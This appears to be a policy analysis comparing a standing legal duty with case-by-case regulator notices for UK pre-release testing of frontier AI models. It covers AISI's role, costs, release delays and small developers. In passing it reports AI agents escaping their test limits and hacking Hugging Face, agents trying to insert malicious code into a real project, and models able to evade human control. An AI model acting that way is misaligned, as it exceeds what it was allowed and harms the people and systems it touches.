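A notice power designed for pre-release access would avoid these gaps, but the regulator would still need to know that a model was coming. In the example above, it needed to know 58 days ahead. It would also need to know enough about the model to describe it in a notice, possibly before the developer had chosen a name or decided which of several versions to sell.

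Public information, such as new data centres, job advertisements and remarks to investors, can suggest that a company is training a large model, but it seldom reveals when the model will be ready. The regulator could also use a power to demand information before demanding access. It might write to the leading developers every three months and ask what they planned to release in the next six months. This would work fairly well while there were only a handful of leading developers, provided that they had to correct their answers when their plans changed.

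The EU relies on a standing duty to find out about models. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic risk threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model during training, even though its right to test the model at that point is doubtful.

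A British law could use the same combination and add the missing right to test. Parliament would then be imposing a standing duty, though a light one, because sending a notification is much less work than handing over a model. Without that duty, the regulator's best source of information about forthcoming models would be the developers, who now tell AISI about them voluntarily. A notice power alone would therefore still depend on the voluntary cooperation it is meant to replace.

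### Whether an unused power helps

Supporters of a notice power can reply that the regulator would seldom need to use it, and might never do so, because the possibility of a notice would strengthen AISI's position. A developer that refuses AISI today can expect the matter to end there. If a regulator could respond with a notice, the developer would compare AISI's request with what the notice might demand. If AISI asked for 20 days and a notice could require 30, with a formal deadline and a possible fine, most companies would agree to the 20.

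This argument is persuasive when applied to companies that have held back from cooperating. Meta, which was not on Narayan's July list, would have more reason to reach an agreement with AISI if a refusal had consequences. The gain would be smaller for a company that already cooperates.

Developers also have to believe the threat, and the September hold is a discouraging precedent. Given Reynolds's fear of losing American models, a developer could reasonably guess that the British government would stop its regulator from defying the White House, or at least make it wait until the dispute was over. The power would then be weakest in the kind of case that has most increased support for it.

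A power to demand access by notice would give a developer little protection from its own government until it was used, because the developer could not cite British law as its reason for giving access before a notice arrived. A company that wanted to cooperate might privately ask for a notice so that it could say it had no choice. The government could sensibly use the power this way, without any hostility towards the company.

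The opposite worry is that compulsion would damage a relationship that mostly works. Developers now give AISI things that a drafter might not think to demand, such as an engineer's time when a test fails for no obvious reason. If these conversations could lead to a notice, the company's lawyers would want to attend, and might advise the engineers to answer only what AISI had asked. AISI would then receive everything the notice demanded but less of the help that developers now volunteer.

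There is little direct evidence for this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But the UK has no law on access to frontier models, so such a law cannot have caused the 7%. The four-point gap between the UK and the EU could come from any of the EU's rules on data, competition or AI. The figures also cover only product releases, and the timing of a release in Britain doesn't show how much access the company gave AISI.

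The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a closer comparison. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers decided whether to sign it in the summer of 2025, knowing that the Commission would get its enforcement powers a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The prospect of compulsion evidently did not stop most of the leading companies from cooperating, though it failed to persuade Meta. The notice power's effect on these decisions is hard to judge, because the Act also imposes standing duties and the code is a convenient way to meet them.

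OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing, so developers may not object to compulsion alone. They would probably resent a power more if they could not foresee its use, particularly if AISI held it. Engineers who helped AISI with a difficult test would then be helping the body that might later serve a notice on their employer.

Parliament could give the power to a separate regulator and leave AISI to do the testing. This would partly protect AISI's working relationship with developers, but the regulator would know less than AISI about upcoming launches. If AISI passed on launch dates that developers had shared in confidence, developers might stop sharing them. If AISI withheld the dates, the regulator could fail to send a notice before the launch. A short notification duty, like the one in Article 52, would spare AISI that choice, because every developer in scope would have to give the regulator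 the dates directly.

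## Which design the UK proposals choose

British politicians and campaigners have argued much more about whether to compel developers than about how. Few of their proposals include draft clauses, so readers often have to infer from a few words whether a proposal means a standing duty or a notice power. A promise to place requirements on developers suggests a standing duty, because developers must act without waiting for a request. A call for powers to compel access suggests notices, because someone has to decide to use those powers. These inferences can be wrong, since people also say "powers" when they mean the law in general, and some of the requirements concern something other than access.

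### Labour's requirements on developers

Labour's first plan was worded as a standing duty. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, ministers promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). As worded, the requirements would apply to a whole class of companies without a regulator having to request anything.

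It is less clear what those companies would have had to do. By September 2024, media reports said the planned bill would make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper produced with people from industry, academia and civil society. Peter Kyle, then a Secretary of State, made a similar pledge, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

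In the best-known of these commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies pledged to assess the risks of their frontier systems, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them and decide what to do if they could not. A law that enforced only these pledges would require companies to test their models, but they could do the testing themselves. Google DeepMind could comply by testing a model, finding the risk tolerable and launching it, even if it refused AISI's request to see the model. To secure access, Parliament would also have had to enforce the earlier Bletchley agreement on pre-deployment testing.

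Labour's manifesto justified binding regulation by the need for safe development and use of AI. That need supports standing duties and case-by-case notices equally well.

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the government had worked on making pre-release tests compulsory under Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham's predecessor, and that this work had later lapsed. Compulsory tests run by a public body would have gone further than the Seoul pledges. But ministers could have compelled tests either through a regulator's notices to individual developers or through an Act that applied to all of them, so we can't tell from this work which design they preferred.

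Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urges Labour to return to its 2024 promise. Ritchie wants safety requirements for the most powerful models, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and thinks that enforcing the Seoul principles could largely achieve this. This would be a standing duty with the same gap as Labour's, because the company might be the only tester. Ritchie argues that regulating models is efficient. If the government wants models to resist users who try to talk them out of their safeguards, it can ask a few frontier companies once instead of asking thousands of businesses that use their models. This is a good argument for regulating developers as well as the businesses that use their models, but a notice served on a developer would be just as efficient in this sense.

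Burnham's government hasn't settled on either design. In October, Breese (2026) described the government in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked in September whether ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements". Her letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

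According to Shehab Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026), Burnham has since set out four principles, including independent verification, but has not committed to new laws. Independent verification need not involve the state, since a private auditor could do it without AISI seeing the model. Reynolds's rejection of mandatory testing, which Business Quarter reported on 7 December, would rule out both designs while it remains the government's position.

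### Prior approval for high-risk systems

The strictest proposal from Parliament is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, made up of MPs and peers, wants a dedicated AI Bill that would require prior approval to supply or use any system that seriously threatened human rights. This is a standing duty because it would bind everyone with such a system, whether or not a regulator had noticed it.

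The committee's main reason is its finding that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. It also found that people often don't know when an AI system has affected them, and that harm can spread quickly and on a huge scale. These findings strengthen the case for checks before release. They also weaken the case for a notice power that relies on complaints, because people can't complain about a system they don't know has affected them.

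Requiring a regulator's approval doesn't necessarily give the regulator access to the model, because it could approve the model after reading the developer's documents and never run it. But in practice, a regulator that can withhold approval can ask for access and wait until the developer provides it.

The proposal's scope fits frontier models less well. A small model that sorts job applications might need approval because it poses a high risk to human rights, while a much more capable general-purpose model might not need approval until someone used it for a sensitive purpose. The committee would place stricter obligations on higher-risk models as well as systems, so Parliament could close this gap by classifying the models themselves. The committee would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those with the capacity to evade human control. Someone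 would have to test a model to find out whether it had that capacity, and the ban would prevent the most harm if the testing happened before release.

According to Rijo, the committee prefers broad principles in the Act, with the details in codes of practice that regulators can update faster. The length of access and the treatment of safeguards could therefore be set in a code, even though the duty to seek approval would be in the Act.

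### Powers to compel access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, comes closest to proposing a notice power. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute called for a dedicated regulator with "powers to compel model access for testing". The regulator could also set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harms.

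The institute's reason is that AISI has excellent technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. If AISI found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, it could tell the developer and the government, but neither AISI nor a regulator could make the developer respond. This explains why the institute wants a regulator to have powers of compulsion, but it is a weaker argument for notices in particular, because a standing duty would also end AISI's dependence on goodwill.

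The case-by-case power to set conditions for release might turn into an approval system. This would happen if every developer had to wait for the regulator to set conditions before launching a model. If the regulator used the power only occasionally, for example to require one model's cyber classifiers to stay on, most developers could launch as they do now.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee uses similar language. In the summary of its November report, it describes the gap as a "lack of statutory powers for model access" and says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. The word "powers" suggests that a public body would decide when to use them, but this is weak evidence, and a statutory duty on every developer would fill the same gap.

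The committee's other recommendations include obligations that would not depend on a request. One of the five approaches it says may be necessary is "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". Such a duty would not secure access by itself, because a developer could comply by releasing a harmless model without showing it to anyone. A developer that gave AISI two months with a model could still be liable for damage the model later caused. But the risk of liability might lead developers to welcome an AISI test as evidence that they had taken care.

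The committee also lists the lack of safety evidence before release as a separate gap. Filling it would probably require every developer to produce evidence before a launch, which resembles a standing duty more than a notice. In the committee's package, access therefore leans towards notices and most of the rest leans towards duties. The committee combines the approaches because it considers each limited on its own.

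### Leaving the details to ministers

The Tony Blair Institute deliberately left the choice open. It argued in 2024 that a narrow bill on frontier AI should impose binding risk-management and reporting obligations on well-resourced developers. Those would be standing duties, but the Institute put model access among the technical details that "should largely not be codified in primary legislation" and that departments, regulators and expert bodies would settle later. Under such a bill, ministers might write regulations requiring access to every frontier model, or give a regulator the power to demand it case by case.

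The institute's reason is that nobody yet knew how best to evaluate frontier models or what the next ones would be able to do, so an Act with detailed requirements might soon be wrong. It also judged that the systems of 2024 posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks, which did not justify a restrictive approach at the time. That argument is harder to maintain after AISI's tests in July 2026, in which agents tried to get malicious code into a real project, but the uncertainty about future models remains.

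Delegation can also delay AISI's right of access. If Parliament had passed the institute's bill in 2025 but ministers had still been consulting on the access regulations in September 2026, the Act would not yet have given AISI any right to Claude Opus 5.5.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* also relies heavily on regulations, though for a very different purpose. It would make it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to develop a system that could disable or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would also restrict steps towards such a system. Ministers would have to make regulations setting out how developers must avoid materially improving dangerous skills, such as cyberattacks or manipulating people. These precautions would be standing duties and affect practically every frontier developer, since current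 models are improving quickly at cyber tasks.

The bill uses individual notices for a separate group, the companies that supply computing power in the UK. The Secretary of State could designate a supplier by giving it notice with reasons, and would have to give priority to those with a large share of the UK supply. A designated supplier would have to record its customers, how much computing power they received and, as far as it knew, what they wanted it for. The Secretary of State could demand these records, which might help a regulator discover a large training run early, although a developer could avoid appearing in them by training abroad.

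None of these provisions requires a developer to hand over a model for testing. Ministers might try to add outside tests to the list of precautions, but the regulations must aim at avoiding improvements in dangerous skills. Tests during training could serve that aim, because a developer could stop training when a dangerous skill began to improve. Testing a finished model two weeks before launch would be too late. The bill mixes duties and notices without giving a reason for the division, and neither part amounts to an access regime.

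Few of these proposals say exactly who would demand access to a model:

| Proposal | Design | Deciding words | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's 2024 plan | Standing duty, perhaps only for companies to run their own tests | "place requirements on those working to develop" | Not named |
| Burnham's government | Undecided | Independent verification as a principle, with no commitment to a law | Not named |
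| Ritchie | Standing duty to test | "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | A new regulator, separate from AISI |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Standing duty to obtain approval | "prior approval" | A single AI regulator |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Notice power | "powers to compel model access", in MLex's summary | A dedicated regulator |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Mixture, with access leaning towards notices | "statutory powers for model access" | Not named in its summary |
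| Tony Blair Institute | Undecided on access, with standing duties on risk management | "should largely not be codified" | Departments, regulators or expert bodies |
| ControlAI's bill | Mixture, with no access requirement in its duties or notices | "prescribe precautions" and "may designate" | The Secretary of State |

### AISI or a separate regulator

The proposals disagree most sharply about AISI's role. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. In an earlier brief, ControlAI proposed making AISI the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models, and noted that the government had already promised to make it a statutory body. But that promise would not necessarily give AISI any power over developers, because an Act could guarantee its existence and its independence from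 ministers and still leave it asking companies for models, as it does now.

That is roughly what the Tony Blair Institute wants. It would make AISI a statutory technical body with operational freedom, but argues that giving AISI regulatory powers would undermine the trust that makes companies willing to work with it. Its model is the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. The comparison is useful, but it makes the plan look better than it is, because the Guardian doesn't need companies to hand over unreleased products.

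The best argument for making AISI the regulator is that it already has the expertise. As of 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators build their AI capabilities. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI for staff or depend on its advice. If AISI held the power, the people who understood a model could decide what to demand without first explaining their worries to another body.

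However, developers might tell AISI less if it could use their answers against them. Ritchie takes this concern seriously and would keep AISI separate from the regulator, with strict limits on what AISI could share. AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom, and Ritchie says financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago. Separation would probably be harder to maintain with a regulator of frontier models, which would want AISI's information before almost every decision, while the other two regulators need it only occasionally.

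Ritchie also doubts that goodwill will last if the government does nothing. If AISI tells a company about a new danger and it releases the model anyway, the warning could help someone sue the company for negligence. As models become more dangerous, companies may prefer not to know what AISI would find. If that's right, keeping AISI free of regulatory powers would protect a relationship that was already weakening for other reasons.

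Keeping AISI's testing separate from enforcement is much easier under a standing duty. The Act could require every in-scope developer to give AISI its model 30 days before launch, and a separate regulator could penalise those that didn't. AISI would not choose which companies to compel, and the regulator would need to know only whether the right model had arrived on time. If a developer delivered a version with its cyber classifiers still on when the law required them off, AISI would have to report this, but it could keep its test results and its conversations with engineers to itself. AISI would still be giving evidence against a company it worked with, which might cause some resentment, though probably less than if it had chosen to compel that company.

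A regulator with a notice power would need much more information from AISI than one enforcing a standing duty, because it would want to know about worrying test results as well as launch dates. If AISI could share this freely, developers would reasonably conclude that AISI was choosing who received notices. Anyone who shares the Tony Blair Institute's view of AISI therefore has a reason to prefer a standing duty, or at least a notice power that does not depend on AISI for information.

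However, strict separation would not address the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint. AISI could get every model on time, find a serious danger in one, and be forbidden to tell the regulator with the power to act. Parliament could deal with this by listing the findings that AISI must report, such as that a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers would then know in advance which results would reach the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute already accepts some sharing with sector regulators and the public for clearly defined purposes.

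A minister could hold the power instead, as in ControlAI's bill. The Tony Blair Institute mentions interim powers for secretaries of state as one option if Parliament delays creating a regulator. This would suit a notice power, because a minister could start issuing notices without waiting for a new body to hire staff. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. That need not include decisions about access, because deciding whether AISI may examine a model is a much smaller decision than deciding whether the public should live with its risks. Parliament could reserve decisions about acceptable risk for ministers and either give decisions about access to a regulator or settle them in the Act.

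## Predictability and cost for developers

A developer planning to launch a frontier model needs to know whether it must give the government access, what it must provide, and how long this will delay the release. A law can make one of these predictable without the others. Under a standing duty, for example, a developer knows whether it must give access but may know very little about the terms or the delay.

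### Whether, what and how long

Under a duty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a company can work out whether a planned model is in scope before it starts training. Under a notice power, it finds out only when it receives a notice or reaches launch day without one. This matters less for a company about to launch its most capable model yet, which could safely assume that it would receive a notice because there are only about five frontier labs. The company would be less sure about a smaller, cheaper version of the same model, or an update that mainly improved its coding.

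A duty gives this certainty only if the threshold is public. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, but it shows how a general scheme can leave developers unsure whether their models are covered. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, US agencies will use a classified benchmarking process to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer can't check its plans against a secret threshold, so it would be better off under a notice power with public criteria. Even a developer that followed the order closely could not have foreseen the US directive on Anthropic's models. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the directive came ten days after the order and three days after Fable 5 launched.

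A developer's costs depend more on what it must provide than on whether it is in scope. Opening a customer account for AISI takes minutes, while a version of the model without its cyber classifiers may need separate servers, tighter security and engineers on call. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt shared names for levels of access. In common usage, a black-box tester sees only the model's outputs, a white-box tester can examine its weights and internal workings, and a grey-box tester gets something in between. Shared names would help, but they don't specify whether the safeguards are on, which mattered most in AISI's July tests. A tester can have black-box access to a model with every filter running or with none, so the law would have to specify both the level of access and which safeguards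 are on.

A notice written for one model can set exact terms of access, but the developer learns them late. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a standard list of terms and by promising, for example, not to demand model weights unless a minister agreed.

The length of the delay depends on the period the law allows. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the White House's rejected May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order gives it up to 30. BGR says the 30 days come before the developer's early release to other trusted partners. If those partners received a model two weeks before the public, the government's access could begin 44 days before the public launch.

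A fixed access period needn't delay a launch by its full length, because the developer can prepare the launch while the government tests. Suppose a company needs 20 days after finishing a model to get its servers, prices and documentation ready. If government access began as soon as the model was finished, a 14-day period would not delay the launch, a 30-day period would delay it by ten days and a 90-day period by 70. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Developers could not plan this way around a duty to give access "for as long as necessary", even though they would know for certain that it applied to them.

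Fixed periods would help with notices too. Parliament could require developers to tell the regulator about a launch 75 days ahead, and give the regulator 14 days to start the notice process or lose the chance to do so. A company that had heard nothing by then could go ahead with the launch. If the regulator did act, at least 61 days would remain before the launch, which is enough time for consultation, setting up access and testing, since these might take 58 days in total.

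Published criteria would let many developers predict the regulator's decision. For example, the regulator might say it would normally serve a notice for any model trained with at least three times as much computing power as the developer's last one, or for any open-weight model above a certain size. English courts generally expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to, so developers could rely on such a statement to some extent. But the more exact the criteria, the more the notice power resembles a standing duty. A regulator that wanted to keep its discretion would have to leave developers some uncertainty.

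### When rules are worth writing

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is still the main economic account of a closely related choice, the one between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, while much of a standard's content is set afterwards. If the law forbids only driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides later whether a particular driver went too fast.

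Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because someone has to work out the right limit in advance, but they cost less to apply. Under a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", the driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court has to work it out again in each case. The legislature pays to write a rule once, and the savings recur each time someone applies it. If a rule costs W more to write than a standard and saves A per case, it recovers the extra cost after W/A cases. For illustration, if W were £3 million and A were £0.1 million, the rule would have to cover more than 30 cases to be worth writing.

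The cases also need to be alike. If they differ a lot, one rule will fit many of them badly, and a set of specialised rules will take more work to write while each covers only a few cases. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than with a standard whose meaning becomes clear only after they have acted. A developer told to give "adequate" access might provide too little in good faith.

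Standing duties and notice powers correspond poorly to rules and standards, because a standing duty can be either. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it receives that detail, and neither depends on how many companies the law binds. A duty to give every model to AISI 30 days before launch is a rule, while a duty to give AISI adequate access in good time is a standard, even though it binds exactly the same companies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI, and a standing duty under such a regulator could easily be a standard.

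A notice falls between a rule and a standard. The regulator decides the details for a single model, much as a court would, but before launch. A developer that has received a notice therefore has little to guess. The costs that Kaplow associates with standards arise earlier, when a developer is setting its launch date and doesn't yet know whether it will receive a notice or what the notice will require.

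Frontier models are released often enough for a rule to be worth considering. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted 375 releases of large language models by four companies over eight years, or about 47 a year. Many of those models would fall below any frontier threshold. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models in about two years by December 2025, or roughly 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). On the illustrative figures above, a rule would recover its cost in about eight months at GovAI's rate and two years at AISI's. If Parliament or ministers had to rewrite the rule every year at the same cost, it would never recover that cost at AISI's rate.

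To give access before release, every developer has to choose a version of the model, connect the testers, protect the model and keep it available for a number of days. These steps vary little between companies, so a rule suits them. The tests vary much more. A voice model may need tests of manipulation, an agent may need tests with tools and credentials, and an open-weight model may need attempts to remove its safeguards by further training. A single list of technical requirements would make some developers prepare material that nobody used and let others leave out something important. Kaplow's analysis is therefore a good reason to fix the timetable in advance, but a much weaker reason to fix the technical content.

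### An illustrative cost comparison

The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose a standing duty costs a developer £0.3 million per release, mostly in engineers' time and computing power. Under a notice power, the developer spends £0.05 million per release answering the regulator's screening questions, and another £0.6 million whenever it receives a notice. A notice costs more than routine access because the developer has to work to someone else's deadline, pay lawyers to check the demand and perhaps build a special version of the model. In this example, the two systems cost the same to set up, and the regulator's own spending is left out.

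If p is the share of releases that receive a notice, the average cost per release is £0.3 million under the duty and £0.05 million + p × £0.6 million under notices. The two are equal when

p = (0.3 − 0.05) / 0.6 ≈ 0.42.

For 40 releases, a standing duty would cost developers £12 million. Case-by-case notices would cost £8 million if 10 were issued and £14 million if 20 were. Notices are therefore cheaper as long as fewer than about 42% of releases receive one.

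The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Notices are cheaper below |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Practice cuts the cost of the duty to £0.2m per release | 25% |
| Standard terms cut the cost of each notice to £0.4m | 63% |
| Developers spend another £0.1m on every release in case a notice comes | 25% |
| The duty costs £2m more to set up, spread over 40 releases | 50% |
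| Each notice delays a launch by a week, at £0.1m a day, and the duty delays none | 19% |
| Both the duty and each notice delay a launch by a week, at £0.1m a day | 73% |

Delay has the largest effect, and it can favour either system. A developer that knows about a duty a year ahead can fit the access period into its schedule, whereas an unexpected notice may arrive after it has booked the launch. Notices are then the better choice only if the regulator uses them rarely. But if access always delays a launch by a week, however early the developer plans, notices cause less delay overall because they affect only some releases, while a duty affects every one. The figure of £0.1 million per day of delay is cautious for the largest companies, although a late launch only postpones much of their revenue.

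A careful developer might prepare for a notice that never comes, keeping 30 days free and a version without classifiers ready before every launch. It would then bear most of the cost of a standing duty without the certainty. With clear criteria, it could avoid this expense whenever it could tell that a notice was unlikely.

The share of releases that would receive a notice is hard to estimate. If a regulator served notices about as often as AISI has been testing models, and GovAI's count were the right total, about a third of releases (15 out of 47) would receive one. That is below 42%, so notices would be cheaper. But AISI's 30 models include some from outside GovAI's four companies, and a threshold would remove many smaller releases from the total. If only 25 releases a year were in scope, 15 notices would cover 60% of them, and the duty would be cheaper. The choice of threshold could therefore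 matter as much as the cost of a notice.

### Does regulation delay releases?

Reynolds worries that developers might release their models late in Britain or not at all, which would be a much bigger problem than the costs in the example. Business Quarter points out that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a pre-release requirement could affect many industries at once. GovAI's study, the source of the 7% and 11% figures Smith cites, has the best data on how often such delays happen.

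The researchers compared the availability of the 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. The 11% delayed or withheld in the EU is about 41 releases, and the 7% in the UK is about 26. GovAI's combined total is 68 cases, so it seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets.

The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They "tentatively" attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. Models that handle images, audio or video met greater barriers than text models. In a press article, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout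 in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) opens by blaming data protection rules for the whole 11%, although that figure includes delays with other causes.

This method can show that regulation is a plausible explanation for a delay, but not what the company would have done without it. Companies seldom publish their reasons for a delay, and when they do, blaming a regulator is more comfortable than admitting that a product isn't ready. A delay can also have several causes, which is presumably why GovAI calls regulation the primary cause in those 56 cases and "not necessarily" the sole one. Meta also has a large influence on the results, having delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies.

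Companies held back more models from the EU than from Britain, even though the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. It also suggests that delays may have fallen over time partly because regulators in both places clarified the law. If this is right, much of the delay came from uncertainty about what the rules required, and a clear access duty might cause less delay than a vague one. The evidence is thin, though, because companies also became more commercial and built up their compliance teams over the same period.

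None of this measures the effect of compulsory testing. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release, a result Figueiredo (2026) reported under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after that period ended. No launch in the dataset therefore took place while a European regulator could compel access to the model.

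The recent figures offer little support for Reynolds's argument. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models by overall ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed or withheld no public releases in either market. Some models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw others. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

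A British access law could also cause delays that this kind of study would miss. If a 30-day duty made a developer postpone its launch everywhere by ten days, British and American customers would get the model on the same day and GovAI's measure would show no delay. If the duty applied only to releases in Britain, the developer could launch in the United States at once and make British customers wait 30 days. That delay would appear in the data for every release the duty covered. A notice power with the same wording would have this effect only on the models the regulator chose.

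Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, as saying that policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design AI regulation. OpenAI's rule that a developer may launch once the deadline passes would limit those delays under either standing duties or case-by-case notices.

### Small and new developers

A high threshold can exempt most small companies from a standing duty, but those still covered pay far more in proportion to their size than large companies do. At the illustrative price of £0.3 million, a single release would cost 6% of annual revenue for a company earning £5 million and 0.006% for one earning £5 billion.

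Small companies also have to find out whether the law applies to them. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, shows that a more complex rule can distinguish better between harmful and harmless behaviour, but takes more effort to understand, and some people will decide not to learn it. A test that combined computing power, revenue, research spending and dangerous capabilities might pick out the right models more accurately than computing power alone. But it might also force a ten-person company to hire a lawyer to learn that it was exempt, which the company could find out in a few minutes if the threshold were simple and generous.

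Start-ups that adapt other companies' models are harder to deal with. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends £20,000 fine-tuning it for accountants. If the law counts the original training, the start-up must provide access to a frontier model and faces a bill 15 times its development budget. If the law counts only the start-up's own training, the duty won't apply to it, or to a start-up that spends the same £20,000 removing the model's safeguards. Anthropic's test for materially weaker safeguards could separate the two cases, but it would make the rule more complicated.

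A notice power deals with this more easily, because the regulator can choose not to issue a notice for the accountants' model. A small company that does receive a notice bears a much heavier burden than a large one. The £0.6 million cost is 12% of revenue for the company that earns £5 million. The notice might also delay its only product, while Google would have others to sell in the meantime. An investor considering a young AI company would have to allow for a possible notice even if the regulator never issued one.

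Even a well-funded new company lacks the experience that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have gained from working with AISI for years. These companies can probably guess which models will interest AISI and what its testers will want. If a notice power relied on unwritten habits, established developers would find the regulator much more predictable than their new competitors would. A published duty would reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same text, and published criteria for notices would partly reduce it too. GovAI's suggestion that mature compliance teams helped to reduce delays also implies that new companies will find either system harder at first, though Meta's record shows that size alone doesn't prevent delays.

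Parliament could have the regulator pay a small developer's reasonable costs when it serves a notice. This would protect the company, and having to pay the £0.6 million itself would give the regulator good reason to consider whether the test was worth it. Reimbursement under a standing duty would be harder to justify for the largest developers, since the public would be paying some of the world's richest companies to comply with the law.

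## What each design asks of the regulator

Under either design, the regulator needs people to test the models developers hand over, and few people in the UK can do that well. Standing duties and access notices also create different administrative work before testing begins.

### The work before a test

Under a standing duty, the regulator has to receive every in-scope release. Its staff, or AISI's, must check that the developer has delivered the version it plans to sell, that the connection works and that the right safeguards are off. A model without its safeguards needs protection from the day it arrives, even if nobody ever tests it.

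The number of deliveries depends heavily on how the law treats updates. If every update counted, a developer that updated its model monthly would make twelve deliveries a year. OpenAI's blueprint calls for thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. Even so, Khan thinks the volume of work could grow as versions multiply and companies use more models internally.

Under a notice power, the regulator receives nothing until it asks. Its staff have to follow developers' plans, choose which models to demand access to, draft the notices, consider the developers' replies and sometimes defend a decision before a tribunal. This work needs lawyers and investigators more than engineers. Even unchallenged notices take time, because the regulator has to write each one to withstand a legal challenge.

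As an illustration with invented figures, suppose checking in a delivered model takes five staff-days. With 40 releases a year, a standing duty would take 200 staff-days, or about one person's working year. Under a notice power, suppose two people monitor developers full time (440 days) and the regulator issues twelve notices a year, each taking 30 days to prepare (360 days). Checking in the twelve models adds 60 days, for a total of 860, or about four people's working year. The duty would take more staff time than the notice power only if checking in each model took more than about 29 staff-days, which could happen if every model came without its safeguards and needed its own secure servers.

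A single hard-fought appeal could add hundreds of days of staff time to the notice system. But testing capacity matters much more than paperwork, because four or five people are a small part of the workforce needed for the tests.

### AISI's capacity

On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical specialists. AISI's website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over four years, that money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 45%.

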